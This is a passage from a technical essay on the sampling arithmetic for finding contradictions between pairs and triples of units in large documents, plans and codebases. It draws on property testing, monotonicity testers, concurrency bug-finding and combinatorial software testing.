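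These filters do save money, but Brackin's results undermine the assumption that similar wording is a useful link, meaning one that concentrates flaws. The links in the running case have a gain of 99.9, assuming q is 60%, and nothing in the privacy study comes close. The comparison is a little unfair to the filters, because they worked on pairs that earlier stages had already narrowed down, while the links select from all 499,500 pairs.

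### Estimating the link share

A reviewer could try to estimate q for the artifact at hand. Suppose it has 100 flawed pairs, 60 of them on links, and the reviewer never misses a flaw. Checking all 3,000 links would find those 60, but the reviewer also needs to know how many of the 496,500 unlinked pairs are flawed to work out q. In this example, 40 are, or about one in 12,400.

A random sample of 500 unlinked pairs will contain no flaws 96% of the time. When it contains none, the formula for a clean sample gives an upper limit of about 2,970 flawed unlinked pairs, at 95% confidence. The reviewer already knew that q was above zero, and would learn only that it is at least 60/(60 + 2,970), or 2%.

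Larger samples help only slowly. Even if the unlinked pairs contained no flaws, the reviewer would have to check about 24,200 of them to show that q is above 50%, which is ten weeks' work at a minute per pair. To show that q is at least 90%, the reviewer would have to rule out seven or more unlinked flaws. That would take about 172,900 checks that find no flaw, or nearly a year and a half of work.

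When there are some unlinked flaws to find, the reviewer can estimate their number from the sample. If u is the number of flawed unlinked pairs and f is the fraction of unlinked pairs checked, the standard error of the estimated q is approximately

SE(q) ≈ q(1 − q) · √((1 − f) / (f·u)).

With q at 0.6 and u at 40, a standard error of six percentage points requires f = 0.286, or about 141,900 checks. The sample would contain 11 flawed pairs on average. After more than a year's work, the reviewer could say that q is probably between 50% and 75%.

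The sample has to be this large because flaws are so rare among unlinked pairs. Brackin needed far fewer checks to measure the effect of the similarity cut-off because contradictions were common among the excluded pairs. In the 2026 policies, 486 extra verdicts turned up 27 more contradictions. At a rate of one in 12,400, the same number of verdicts would almost certainly turn up none.

A machine could do most of the checking. If it raises a false alarm on one sound pair in a thousand, the 141,900 checks produce about 142 false alarms and 11 real ones, which a person could go through in a few hours. But the machine would also have to detect linked and unlinked flaws at the same rate. Suppose it detects 80% of the linked flaws and only 50% of the unlinked ones, perhaps because the connection is harder to see when neither file mentions the other. It would then find 48 linked flaws and, after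 scaling up the sample, estimate 20 unlinked ones. The estimate of q would be 71% instead of 60%, and a larger sample would not correct the error.

None of this works when the artifact has only one flaw. Before the reviewer finds it, there is nothing to count, and afterward q no longer matters. The reviewer has to estimate q from other artifacts of the same kind, and past failures are probably the best source. Suppose a company's records contain 100 mismatches between pairs of files, all found because something broke, and 60 of the pairs were linked. The 95% confidence interval for q is then roughly 50% to 70%, slightly narrower than the one from 141,900 checks, and classifying the 100 old bugs might take a few days.

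The count must include only old bugs that nobody found by following links, or it will be circular in the same way as the Wikipedia figure. These bugs are also a biased sample, because they include only flaws that caused visible trouble. Mismatches between linked files may be found sooner, since linked code tends to run together. If so, an estimate of q from these records would be too high for the flaws that are still hidden, which are the ones the reviewer is looking for.

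## Is a small sample enough when flaws are widespread?

A single flaw is the hardest to find by sampling. If repairing the work would mean changing a twentieth of its units, a reviewer can usually find a contradiction after reading a small part of it. *Property testing*, a branch of theoretical computer science, studies how small that part can be.

### What a property tester promises

A property tester looks at a few points of an input and distinguishes inputs that have a property from inputs that are far from having it (Fischer, Lehman and colleagues, 2002, *Monotonicity testing over general poset domains*). An artifact is *ε-far* from sound if its author would have to change at least a fraction ε of the units to remove every flaw. A tester must accept a sound artifact, and reject an ε-far one, with a probability of at least two thirds in each case. Repeating the test raises both probabilities.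 The tester may accept or reject an artifact that is flawed but not ε-far. The testers described below reject only when they find a flawed pair, so with a reliable checker they never reject a sound artifact.

A tester isn't guaranteed to reject an artifact with one contradictory pair. In the running case, changing one unit out of 1,000 removes the contradiction, so the artifact is only 0.001-far from sound. A tester with ε set to 0.05 has to reject only artifacts that need at least 50 changes, so it could accept the Mars Climate Orbiter's software without violating its guarantee.

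Counting flawed pairs doesn't show whether an artifact is ε-far. The novel with one "Catherine" scene and 999 "Katherine" scenes has 999 flawed pairs, but the author can repair it by changing one scene. If half the scenes use each spelling, the author has to change 500 scenes, and the novel is 0.5-far from sound.

### How many units to read

Suppose an artifact has εn flawed pairs, no two of which share a unit, and the reviewer reads s random units together. The sample contains both units of any given pair with probability of about (s/n)², so the expected number of flawed pairs in it is

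εn · (s/n)² = εs²/n.

As in the rule of three, power is about 95% when this number is three, which gives

s = √(3n/ε).

With 10,000 units and ε at 0.05, there are 500 flawed pairs and the reviewer has to read 775 units, or 7.7% of the artifact. With 1,000 units the reviewer has to read 245, and with a million, 7,746, which is less than 1%. Similarly, a group of 23 people has an even chance of including two who share a birthday because 23 people form 253 pairs.

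Checking pairs separately is again much less efficient than reading units together. With 1,000 units and 50 flawed pairs, a perfect reader needs about 29,000 separate checks to match the power of reading 245 units together. In the earlier artifact of 10,000 units, with one flawed pair for every ten units, reading 548 units together replaces 149,500 separate checks if no two flawed pairs share a unit.

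Relational flaws are still harder to find than bad units. If 5% of the units are bad by themselves, an audit of about 60 units finds at least one 95% of the time, however large the artifact is. To find a flawed pair as reliably, the sample has to grow with the square root of n.

The flawed pairs in a real artifact may share units, but an ε-far artifact always has many that don't. For orderings, a lemma by Fischer and colleagues guarantees at least εn/2 such pairs. If we pick flawed pairs one at a time, never reusing a unit, until no more are available, every flawed pair shares a unit with one of the picked pairs. The author could then repair the artifact by changing only the units in the picked pairs. That takes at least εn changes because the artifact is ε-far, and each pair has two units, so there must be at least εn/2 picked pairs. If there are only εn/2 pairs that share no units, the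 sample for 10,000 units grows from 775 to 1,095.

### Two lists that need opposite checks

Reviewers can do better when the units must follow an order. In a story told chronologically, for example, the dates of the scenes should never go backwards, and neither should the time stamps on successive versions of a file. If we write each unit's date as a number, the artifact is sound when the numbers never decrease.

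Orderings are *transitive*. If scene 1 is no later than scene 2, and scene 2 is no later than scene 3, then scene 1 is no later than scene 3. So if a reviewer checks all 999 neighbouring pairs in a list of 1,000 scenes and finds them in order, all 499,500 pairs are in order. This removes the ceiling on link sampling for a lone flaw, because any out-of-order pair has at least one wrong link between its two scenes. When the list is too long to check every neighbouring pair, the reviewer must choose which pairs to sample.

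Two lists show why this is difficult. In the list

2, 1, 4, 3, 6, 5, …, n, n − 1

about half the neighbouring pairs are wrong, but these are the only wrong pairs, so they make up only about 1/n of all pairs. In the list

n/2 + 1, …, n, 1, …, n/2

only one neighbouring pair is wrong, where n is followed by 1. But every number in the first half is larger than every number in the second half, so about half of all pairs are wrong. Both lists are 0.5-far from sound, since repairing either one takes n/2 changes.

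We can call them the swapped list and the shifted list. The table gives the number of checks needed for 95% power. Its last row uses specially chosen pairs, explained below.

| Pairs sampled from | Swapped list, n = 1,000 | Shifted list, n = 1,000 | Swapped list, n = 10,000 | Shifted list, n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring pairs | 5 | 950 | 5 | 9,500 |
| All pairs | about 2,980 | 5 | about 29,900 | 5 |
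| Chosen pairs | 47 | 47 | 67 | 67 |

A reviewer who doesn't know which kind of list to expect could split the checks evenly between neighbouring pairs and random pairs. Ten checks would then catch either list about 97% of the time. But some lists are hard to catch with either kind of pair. If a list of a million units is divided into blocks of 1,000 and the two halves of each block are swapped, the list is still 0.5-far from sound, but only 0.1% of neighbouring pairs and 0.05% of all pairs are wrong. An even split needs about 4,000 checks for this list.

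### Choosing pairs through hubs

The chosen pairs in the table come from a construction described in Raskhodnikova's survey *Transitive-Closure Spanners*. The reviewer takes the middle unit of the list as a hub and pairs it with every other unit. Removing the hub leaves two shorter lists, and the reviewer repeats the process on each until every remaining list is a single unit. There are about log₂ n rounds and each adds at most n pairs, so the total is at most n log₂ n. For 1,000 units, the construction produces 7,987 pairs, or 1.6% of all pairs.

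Any two units are now at most two steps apart. At some round, a hub either separates them, so both are paired with it, or is one of them, so they are paired with each other. A set of pairs with this property is called a *2-transitive-closure spanner*. Bhattacharyya, Grigorescu and colleagues introduced the term in *Transitive-Closure Spanners* (2008), a paper with the same title as the survey. They noticed that researchers in several fields had been rediscovering such structures for 20 years.

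Sampling from these pairs works because every out-of-order pair leads to a wrong chosen pair that contains at least one of its two units. Two units u and v are out of order when u comes before v but has a larger number. If u and v are paired directly, that chosen pair is wrong. Otherwise, both are paired with a hub h that lies between them. If the numbers never decreased from u to h to v, u and v would be in order, so at least one of the pairs (u, h) and (h, v) is wrong.

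An ε-far list has at least εn/2 out-of-order pairs with no unit in common. Several of these could lead to the same chosen pair, but no more than two, because a chosen pair has only two units and each belongs to at most one of the out-of-order pairs. At least εn/4 of the chosen pairs are therefore wrong. If there are S chosen pairs in all, a random one is wrong with probability of at least εn/(4S), and

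12S/(εn)

checks give about 95% power. Since S is at most n log₂ n, the number of checks grows only with log n. (The original proof by Bhattacharyya and colleagues assumed that each out-of-order pair leads to a different chosen pair. Raskhodnikova allows for two, which doubles the number of checks.)

The swapped and shifted lists need fewer checks than this guarantee requires. For the list of 1,000 units, the 7,987 chosen pairs include every neighbouring pair, and therefore all 500 wrong pairs in the swapped list. In the shifted list, the first hub is the unit numbered 1,000, which is out of order with all 500 units after it. In both cases, 500 of the chosen pairs, or 6.3%, are wrong. The list of a million units with swapped blocks needs at most about 214 checks from the chosen pairs, compared with 4,000 for the even split.

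Sampling takes fewer checks than going through every neighbouring pair only when the work is large. With 1,000 units and ε at 0.05, the formula gives about 1,900 checks, almost twice the 999 needed to check all neighbouring pairs and be certain. With a million units, it gives about 4,300, compared with 999,999 for all neighbouring pairs.

Three steps are not enough. In an example adapted from Raskhodnikova, a collection has 1,000 documents. Documents 1 to 499 all feed into document 500, which feeds into document 501, which feeds into documents 502 to 1,000. Any two ordered documents are at most three links apart. Suppose the first 500 documents have the date 2 and the rest have the date 1. Every document in the first half is then out of order with every document in the second half, so the collection is 0.5-far from sound. But only the link from 500 to 501 is wrong, and a reviewer who samples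 100 of the 999 links has about a 10% chance of finding it. If ordered documents are at most two links apart, each out-of-order pair has a wrong link that includes one of its two documents, so widespread disorder produces many wrong links. With three links, all the out-of-order pairs can share a single wrong link in the middle.

### Orderings with branches

The steps of a plan or the files of a codebase usually form a branching order, in which some units must come before others and many have no order between them. Some of these orders have small sets of two-step pairs. If the links can be drawn on paper without crossing, the tester by Bhattacharyya and colleagues needs a number of checks that grows with (log n)²/ε, while earlier testers needed about √n.

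Other branching orders have no small set of this kind. If each of 500 files has to be older than each of another 500, there are 250,000 ordered pairs and no file in between to serve as a hub, so the set must include every pair. For any ordering, the reviewer can instead read about √(n/ε) units together, which Fischer and colleagues proved sufficient up to a constant factor.

A recent result shows when an even split between links and distant pairs does better. Yoshida (2026), in *Testing Monotonicity of Real-Valued Functions on DAGs*, counts two things: the m direct links, leaving out any that follow from the others, and the ℓ *reachable pairs*, in which one unit comes before the other through a chain of one or more links. The tester samples equally many of each and rejects if any sampled pair is out of order. The number of units it has to read is at most a constant times

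√(mℓ) / (εn).

The proof considers two cases, which correspond to the swapped and shifted lists. If many direct links are wrong, a random sample of links will include one. If few are wrong, each must account for many out-of-order pairs. In an out-of-order pair, the later unit has the smaller number, so the number must drop at some link in the chain from the earlier unit to the later one. The proof assigns the pair to the first link where it drops.

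Suppose k such pairs are assigned to the same link, with k different earlier units and k different later ones. Every earlier unit leads to that link, and the link leads to every later unit, so all k² combinations of an earlier unit and a later unit are reachable pairs. At least half the earlier units have numbers at or above their median. Each later unit has a smaller number than the earlier unit it was paired with, so at least half the later units have numbers below that median. Combining any of these earlier units with any of these later units gives a pair that is out of order, so at least k²/4 of the reachable pairs are out of order.

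An ε-far artifact has more than εn pairs to assign. (Here a unit may appear once as the earlier half of a pair and once as the later half.) If only F direct links are wrong, the total number of out-of-order pairs is smallest when each link accounts for εn/F of them, so there are at least

F · (εn/F)² / 4 = (εn)² / (4F)

out-of-order pairs. The shifted list of 1,000 has one wrong link, so the formula guarantees 62,500 such pairs, and the actual number is 250,000. The swapped list has 500 wrong links, and the formula guarantees 125 where there are 500.

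When wrong links are rare, out-of-order pairs are common, so a sample that includes both links and reachable pairs has a good chance of containing a flaw. For 95% power, 6√(mℓ)/(εn) checks of each kind are enough. Suppose a project has a million files (n) and three million links (m), and the average file comes before 50 others, which makes 50 million reachable pairs (ℓ). With ε at 0.05, the reviewer checks 1,470 links and 1,470 reachable pairs, which takes 49 hours at a minute each. Checking every link would take 24 years of full-time work.

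With 1,000 units, 3,000 links and the same average of 50, the formula again gives 2,940 checks. The reviewer might as well check all 3,000 links and be sure of finding any flaw in the ordering.

Yoshida also gives a tester that takes about m^(1/3)/ε^(2/3) readings regardless of ℓ, which is useful when long chains make most pairs reachable. It samples direct links and two separate sets of units, then compares every unit in one set with every unit in the other that has to come after it. Ignoring constant factors, the project of a million files would take about 1,060 readings, compared with 245 for sampling links and reachable pairs and 4,470 for reading units together.

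### Why no cleverer sample does much better

Yoshida proves that, for some orderings, these numbers are close to the minimum for testers that choose all their units before reading any. One construction has two layers of units, with links only from the first layer to the second. The links include many groups, each of which pairs up a large share of the units, with no unit in more than one of its pairs. The hidden group is picked at random.

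In the sound version, the two units on each link of the hidden group have the same number, raised by the same random amount. In the flawed version, the second unit is raised by a different amount, which puts three quarters of these links out of order. Any unit by itself looks the same in both versions, so the tester can tell the versions apart only if it reads both units on a link in the hidden group.

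A sample of s units contains both ends of at most s²/4 links, and each link belongs to only one group. If there are g groups, the probability that the sample includes a complete link from the hidden group is at most s²/(4g). The tester needs a sample of about √g units to have a reasonable chance, and the construction makes g almost as large as n. For units with only two possible values, the best general minimum that Fischer and colleagues could prove grows more slowly than any fixed power of n.

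The minimum applies to the hardest orderings with a given number of links and reachable pairs, and others can be much easier. A simple list has about n links and n²/2 reachable pairs. Some orderings with similar counts need about n^(1/3) readings, but the list itself needs only about log n when hubs are used. A reviewer who chooses what to read next based on what they have already read might also do better than the minimum, since the proof doesn't cover such reviewers.

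### Flaws that are not about order

Hubs and chains of links work only for transitive relations, and most contradictions are not transitive. If the heroine's eyes are blue in scene 1 and brown in scene 3, and scene 2 doesn't mention them, scene 2 agrees with both. A reviewer who compared every scene with scene 2 would miss the contradiction. Only the result for reading √(3n/ε) units together still applies, because it requires only flawed pairs that share no units.

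Raskhodnikova notes, however, that the hub method works for any transitive property of pairs in a list, not just order. One example is a limit on how fast a value can change. Suppose a character travels along a single road at no more than 50 kilometres an hour. If the journeys from scene 1 to scene 2 and from scene 2 to scene 3 are both possible, so is the journey from scene 1 to scene 3. A reviewer could look for impossible journeys by comparing the chosen pairs.

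Fischer and colleagues also prove that testing whether yes-or-no decisions satisfy a set of rules, each concerning two decisions, is equivalent to testing an ordering. In the hospital plan, one rule might be that if the power is off on Saturday, the freezers can't be on the third floor. Such rules are implications, which form chains. Reading a number of decisions proportional to √(n/ε) is therefore enough to detect a plan that is ε-far from satisfying its rules. But the reviewer has to know all the rules beforehand, and the original plan went wrong because nobody had connected the power with the freezers.

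In *Streaming Algorithms for Monotonicity Testing*, Azarmehr, Behnezhad and colleagues (2026) point out that nearly all work on testing orderings assumes the links are known and counts only how many values the tester looks up. They study the opposite case, where the values fit in memory but the links don't. Their algorithm has to read the full list of links about √n times to estimate how many units need changing. Even finding out whether one unit has to come before another can take many passes, because the chain of links between them may be long.

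Counting only the units read also understates the work of joint reading. This hardly matters for dates, since a program can sort 775 of them instantly once somebody has read them. But a sample of 775 units of prose contains about 300,000 pairs, and the reader has to notice a contradiction in any of them. For the Wikipedia facts that Semnani and colleagues studied, a sample of about 660,000 would be enough if the contradictory facts form separate pairs, but it would contain about 218 billion pairs to check.

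If the reviewer can handle only 100 units at a time, the number of unit readings needed grows in proportion to the artifact's size instead of its square root. With 10,000 units and ε at 0.05, the reviewer needs about 61 batches, or 6,100 unit readings instead of 775. With 100,000 units, the reviewer needs about 606 batches. In both cases, the readings amount to about 61% of the artifact.

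## What changes when a flaw needs three or more units?

Some flaws appear only when a reviewer considers three or more units together, even though any two of those units are consistent. A reviewer who compares all 499,500 pairs and catches every contradiction between them can therefore still approve a plan that nobody can carry out.

### Three units that conflict when no two do

Suppose the hospital's moving plan contains three requirements, written by different managers. Step 120 requires the pharmacy to move before the wards, step 455 requires the wards to move before the kitchen, and step 830 requires the kitchen to move before the pharmacy. Any two of these are compatible, but no order of moves satisfies all three. A scheduling program would have found the conflict at once, but because the plan is written in prose, a reader has to notice it.

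A circular ordering can include every step in a plan. If each of 1,000 steps has to come before the next and the last has to come before the first, the witness contains all 1,000 steps, because deleting any one of them makes the rest consistent. *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* gives a similar example with a ring of yes-or-no values, in which each claim requires two neighbouring values to be either equal or different. The ring is consistent only if the number of "different" claims is even, so switching any one claim between "equal" and "different" changes whether the ring is consistent.

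A third document can also bring two others into conflict. Gokul, Tenneti and Nakkiran (2025), in *Contradiction Detection in RAG Systems*, give the example of a family called Smith. In one document the Smiths always holiday in the tropics in winter, and in another they ski every winter. Both can be true if they take two holidays. According to a third document, they take only one holiday a year, always in winter. (A strict reader might want a fourth document to rule out a ski slope near the Smiths' home, so the witness size depends partly on what the reader takes for granted.)

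Gokul and colleagues had a language model write several hundred such triples and showed 40 of them to two expert annotators. The annotators had all three documents in front of them but found a conflict in only 17 triples, a recall of about 43% if every triple contained one. Some may not have. In one example printed in the paper, two of the three documents are identical. The annotators did much better on documents that contradicted themselves or one other document, recognising 84 out of 100. The language models in the study, all from the Claude 3 and Llama 3 families, were also better at detecting contradictions between two documents than those that needed a third.

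### How the arithmetic changes

There are n ways to choose the first unit of a set, n − 1 ways to choose the second, and so on. Each set of k units comes up in k! different orders, so the number of sets is

C(n, k) = n(n − 1)…(n − k + 1) / k! ≈ n^k / k!.

With 1,000 units there are 166,167,000 triples. If one of them is flawed, a random sample of 500 triples has about a one in 332,000 chance of including it. For a 95% chance, the reviewer would have to check 158 million triples, which at a minute each would take about 1,300 working years. With ten times as many units, the reviewer would have to check about a thousand times as many triples for the same chance, compared with about a hundred times as many pairs for a flaw between two units.

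For joint reading, the chance that a random batch of s units contains the whole witness is

s(s − 1)…(s − k + 1) / (n(n − 1)…(n − k + 1)) ≈ (s/n)^k.

The table assumes 1,000 units, a single flaw and a perfect reader. In the last column, the reviewer divides the whole work at random into ten batches of 100.

| Witness size (k) | Sets of k units | 500 random sets | One batch of 100 | Ten batches of 100 |
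|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 499,500 | 0.1% | 0.99% | 9.9% |
| 3 | 166 million | 0.0003% | 0.10% | 0.97% |
| 4 | 41 billion | 0.000001% | 0.009% | 0.09% |
| 5 | 8.3 trillion | 0.000000006% | 0.0009% | 0.009% |

Joint reading helps even more with triples than with pairs. Reading 100 units together covers 4,851 times as many triples as reading the same number of units three at a time, but only 99 times as many pairs as reading them two at a time. Even so, a 95% chance of finding a lone flawed triple takes about 3,080 random batches of 100. At half a minute per unit, that is about 15 months of reading, compared with six weeks for a pair.

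The best batch size also increases. With a fixed amount of reading, the chance of finding a flaw is roughly proportional to s^(k−1) · σ(s), so for triples, doubling the batch size improves that chance unless recall falls below a quarter of its previous value. The hypothetical reader whose recall halves with every 100 units should read pairs in batches of about 144 and triples in batches of about 290, where recall is 13%. A real reader's recall would probably fall faster for triples, since the reader has to think of three passages at once, as in the CTC-Bench task of finding three passages whose counts add up to a given total.

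Once a reviewer knows that a batch contains a conflict, finding the units responsible takes little work. *Global Consistency Repair* uses QuickXplain, an algorithm that repeatedly splits the batch in two and checks whether either half is inconsistent by itself. If one is, the search continues there. Otherwise, the conflict crosses the split, so the algorithm keeps one half as background while it narrows down the other, then swaps them. Checking each half only by itself would miss such a conflict, and a random split divides a flawed triple 75% of the time.

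QuickXplain can isolate a flaw of k units in an inconsistent batch of s units with a number of questions at most proportional to k log s. For a triple in a batch of 100, this means a few dozen questions, although the batch contains 161,700 triples. But the judge answering them must reliably tell whether 50 or 100 units are consistent, and *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* warns that language models become less dependable at this as the set grows. QuickXplain therefore saves work only after someone has noticed that something is wrong.

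### What links restore

A reviewer can again use dependency links to narrow the search. Three units form a connected triple if at least two links join them. The running case, with six links per unit and few closed loops, has about 15,000 connected triples, one for each two-step pair counted earlier.

Checking 500 of the 15,000 connected triples finds a lone flawed triple with a probability of 3.3% times the share of such flaws that lie on connected triples. There seems to be no published figure for this share, but it is probably lower than the link share for pairs because two links must be on record instead of one. If each link is on record with a probability of 0.6, independently of the other, the share is 36% and the power is 1.2%. This is low, but about 4,000 times the power of checking 500 random triples. Checking all 15,000 connected triples would take about six weeks and raise the power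 to 36%.

For larger witnesses, known bounds limit the number of connected sets when no unit has more than D links. *The Voter Model with Opinion Graph* (2026) gives a short proof of one. In a connected set of k units, a tree of links joins any given unit to the other k − 1. The tree has at most 4^(k−1) shapes, and each new unit must be one of the at most D neighbours of the unit it is attached to. A given unit therefore belongs to at most (4D)^(k−1) connected sets of k units.

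A tighter bound appears in *Left and right convergence of graphs with bounded degree* (2010). A given unit belongs to at most

(1/k) · C(kD, k − 1)

connected sets. With D = 6 and k = 3, this is 51. Adding up over 1,000 units counts each triple three times, so there are at most 17,000 connected triples, close to the estimate of 15,000. For four units the limit is 126,500 sets, and for five it is about 1.1 million. If the flaw lies on a connected set, 500 checks find it at least 0.4% of the time for four units and 0.05% for five.

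If D stays the same as the artifact grows, the number of connected sets grows only in proportion to n, whatever the witness size. The power of a fixed budget then falls as 1/n instead of 1/n^k.

Heavily linked units weaken this result. A unit with d links (where d is at least k) belongs to at least C(d, k − 1) connected sets of k units, because it connects any k − 1 of its neighbours (*Efficient and near-optimal algorithms for sampling small connected subgraphs*, 2020). One utility file linked to all 999 others creates 498,501 connected triples, and the power of 500 checks drops from 3.3% to about 0.1%, before allowing for flaws in unconnected triples. Putting such files in a separate group therefore matters even more here than for pairs.

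### Bugs that depend on the order of events

Software testers face the same problem when a bug depends on several events happening in a particular order. A concurrent program runs several *threads*, or sequences of instructions that take turns, and a scheduler decides which thread runs next. With t threads and L steps there are roughly t^L possible schedules, and a bug may appear in very few of them.

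*A Randomized Scheduler with Probabilistic Guarantees of Finding Bugs* (Burckhardt, Kothari and colleagues, 2010) defines the *depth* of a bug, d, as the smallest number of ordering constraints that is enough to trigger it. If the bug occurs when one thread uses an object before another has created it, the depth is one. If it occurs when one thread checks that an object exists and a second thread deletes the object before the first uses it, the depth is two, because the deletion has to come after the check and before the use.

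Choosing the next thread at random at every step works badly even at depth one. If the first thread has to finish 100 steps before the second takes its first, a fair coin would have to choose the first thread 100 times in a row. Burckhardt and colleagues' method, called *probabilistic concurrency testing*, makes far fewer random choices:

1. It gives the threads random priorities and always runs the highest-priority thread that isn't waiting for something.
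2. It picks d − 1 of the L steps at random as *change points*.
3. When a thread reaches a change point, its priority drops below all the starting priorities, to a level set in advance for that point.

Each run then finds a given bug of depth d with a probability of at least

1 / (t · L^(d−1)).

At depth one, it is enough for the thread that has to run late to start with the lowest priority, which has probability 1/t. Each further constraint needs a change point at one particular step, which has probability 1/L. In the deleted-object example, the second thread must start with the lowest priority, and the first must reach a change point just after its check. The second thread then deletes the object before the first resumes.

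With two threads and 1,000 steps, the guaranteed chance of finding a bug is one in two at depth one, one in 2,000 at depth two and one in two million at depth three. Deep bugs are still harder to find in longer programs, but the difficulty grows as a power of L instead of exponentially.

Burckhardt and colleagues ran the method a million times on each of six programs with known bugs. For comparison, they inserted random delays and tried ordinary stress testing, which runs the program under heavy load.

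| Program | Bug depth | Guaranteed | Measured | Stress testing | Random delays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FFT | 1 | 50% | 50% | 6% | 27% |
| LU | 1 | 50% | 50% | 7% | 39% |
| Barnes | 1 | 50% | 49.2% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Pbzip2 | 2 | 0.01% | 70.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Work-stealing queue | 2 | 0.03% | 0.2% | 0% | 0.1% |
| Dryad | 2 | 0.002% | 16.4% | 0% | 0% |

Barnes fell just short of its guarantee because the tool sometimes lowers a thread's priority to stop it waiting forever. Pbzip2 did far better than its guarantee because the tool delays the end of the program anyway, which satisfies one of the two constraints. The method also found previously unknown bugs in Firefox and Internet Explorer.

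The guarantee is based on a single way to trigger a bug, but real bugs often have several. When Burckhardt and colleagues increased the threads in the work-stealing queue from 2 to 65, the guaranteed probability of finding the bug fell but the measured probability rose, because each new thread offered another chance to trigger it. For the same reason, a mistake that appears in many pairs is easier to find.

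They also reduced L by placing change points only at steps where threads communicate. For Dryad, this left 9,631 steps, and further optimisations, such as skipping stretches in which only one thread could run, cut this to 1,990. A reviewer could similarly leave out units that can't be part of a flaw, and the larger the witness, the more this helps. Halving the number of units multiplies the chance of finding a lone pair by about four and the chance of finding a lone triple by about eight.

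### When one test covers many combinations

Random testing sometimes works much better than these figures suggest. In *Why Is Random Testing Effective for Partition Tolerance Bugs?*, Majumdar and Niksic (2018) set out to explain the success of Jepsen, a tool that tests databases and similar systems that run across several machines. Jepsen issues random operations and randomly cuts network connections so that some machines can't reach others. It has found subtle bugs in many widely used systems, often within seconds.

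Suppose there are m goals to cover, and a random test covers any given goal with a probability of at least p. After T independent tests, the chance that a given goal is still uncovered is at most (1 − p)^T, which is less than e^(−pT). The chance that any of the m goals is uncovered is at most m times as large. To keep this below ε (here a probability of failure, not a distance from soundness), it is enough to run

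T = (ln m + ln(1/ε)) / p

tests. Since m enters only through its logarithm, a huge number of goals costs little as long as p is reasonably large.

One bug found with Jepsen appeared when a network cut separated the lead machine of Chronos, a job scheduler, from the lead machine of Zookeeper, a data store that Chronos relies on. The tester doesn't know in advance which two machines matter, so the tester must separate every pair at least once. A random cut into two groups separates any given pair slightly more than half the time. For 1,000 machines, 24 random cuts have at least a 95% chance of separating all 499,500 pairs. A random cut into three groups puts any given three machines in different groups at least two ninths of the time, so 99 such cuts are enough for all 166 million triples.

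A reviewer who reads three units at a time gets no such help from the formula. Each check covers one triple, so p is 1/166,167,000 and T is about 3.6 billion, 22 times the number of checks needed to go through every triple once. With batches of 100, p is about 0.1%, and covering every triple with 95% probability takes about 22,500 batches. With batches of 500, p is about one eighth, and 176 batches are enough. For p to stay constant as the artifact grows, each batch has to contain a fixed fraction of the units, and the reader has to notice a flaw among all of them. A network cut affects every machine at once, so a tester gets this coverage without extra work.

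Majumdar and Niksic acknowledge that a test can cover a combination without exposing the bug, because the tester still needs a way to recognise a wrong result. They also warn that small sets of tests don't always exist. For probabilistic concurrency testing, p is only 1/(t · L^(d−1)), so the number of runs needed to cover every combination of d constraints grows at least as fast as L^(d−1).

A single test of a program's settings can also cover many combinations, because it gives every setting a value. A program with ten on-off settings has 120 possible groups of three settings, and each group can be set in eight ways, which makes 960 combinations. Each test covers 120 of these. In an example from LogiGear Magazine's *combinatorial software testing*, 13 tests cover all 960, whereas trying every configuration would take 1,024. Testers call such a set of tests a *covering array*.

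### How many conditions real failures need

A tester still has to decide how large the combinations should be. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, counted the conditions needed to trigger real failures. If a microwave oven fails when the power is on high and the timer is set to 20 minutes, the count is two. They analysed 329 error reports from a NASA system for managing scientific data and compared them with earlier studies of other software. None of the failures needed more than six conditions.

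Among 109 recalls of medical devices, testing every pair of settings would have exposed 97% of the faults, and the most complex fault needed four conditions to trigger it. In early versions of the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of failures. Testing pairs was less effective on the planning software of a NASA spacecraft, where it caught over 80% of some kinds of bug but only about half of those in the engine and the interface.

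Later work by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) found similar results. *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures* lists studies in which the most complex failures required four to six conditions; one of these studies used deliberately planted errors. *Our Research Program* extends the finding to thousands of failure reports, in which all or nearly all failures involved six variables or fewer. NIST calls this the *interaction rule* and recommends testing all combinations of four to six values where strong assurance matters.

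The rule may partly reflect which failures people manage to explain. The recall study excluded 233 of its 342 recalls because the records didn't show how many conditions were involved. Failures that need many conditions may be common among those 233, since they are harder to reproduce and describe. *The Relationship between Software Bug Type and Number of Factors Involved in Failures* (Ratliff, Kuhn and colleagues, 2016) reports that types of bugs that are hard to reproduce tend to involve more interacting factors. Failures that need ten conditions may also be so rare in use that nobody has reported them yet.

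The number of conditions that trigger a failure can differ from the witness size, the number of units a reviewer must compare to find the flaw. Kuhn and colleagues cite the 1996 loss of the Ariane 5 rocket as a failure with one condition, a horizontal velocity higher than Ariane 4's. But a reviewer could have found the flaw only by comparing two units, the new rocket's flight path and the code, which failed to convert such a large number. The data make it plausible that most relational flaws in software have small witnesses, but they don't measure witness size or cover novels or plans.

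### When flawed triples are widespread

Widespread flaws are again easier to find. Suppose an artifact has εn flawed triples, no two of which share a unit. A batch of s units contains about εs³/n² of them on average, and setting this to three for 95% power gives

s = (3n²/ε)^(1/3).

When a flaw needs three units, the required sample grows as n^(2/3) instead of the square root of n. With ε at 0.05, the reviewer has to read 391 of 1,000 units or 1,817 of 10,000, compared with 245 and 775 for flawed pairs.

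A stronger assumption removes the dependence on n. Suppose a codebase has a rule that any two files may share data, but no three may all share data with one another. If we draw a line between every two files that share data, each violation is a triangle. Suppose the programmers would have to remove at least εn² of these lines to eliminate every triangle. (This measures the distance from soundness in lines, not units.) The *triangle removal lemma*, which Imre Ruzsa and Endre Szemerédi proved in the 1970s, guarantees that there are at least δn³ triangles, where δ depends on ε but not on n.

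The number of triples also grows as n³, so a random triple has at least a 6δ probability of being a triangle. About 1/(2δ) random triples therefore give 95% power, whether the codebase has a thousand files or a billion.

A much simpler argument, the one used earlier for flawed pairs, gives a weaker guarantee. Suppose the reviewer picks triangles that share no lines until no more are available. Removing the three lines of each would leave no triangles, so the reviewer must have picked at least εn²/3 triangles. These make up about 2ε/n of all triples, so 3n/(2ε) random checks are enough for 95% power. With ε at 0.05, this is about 30,000 checks for 1,000 files and 30 million for a million files. The lemma shows that the number of checks needed eventually stops growing.

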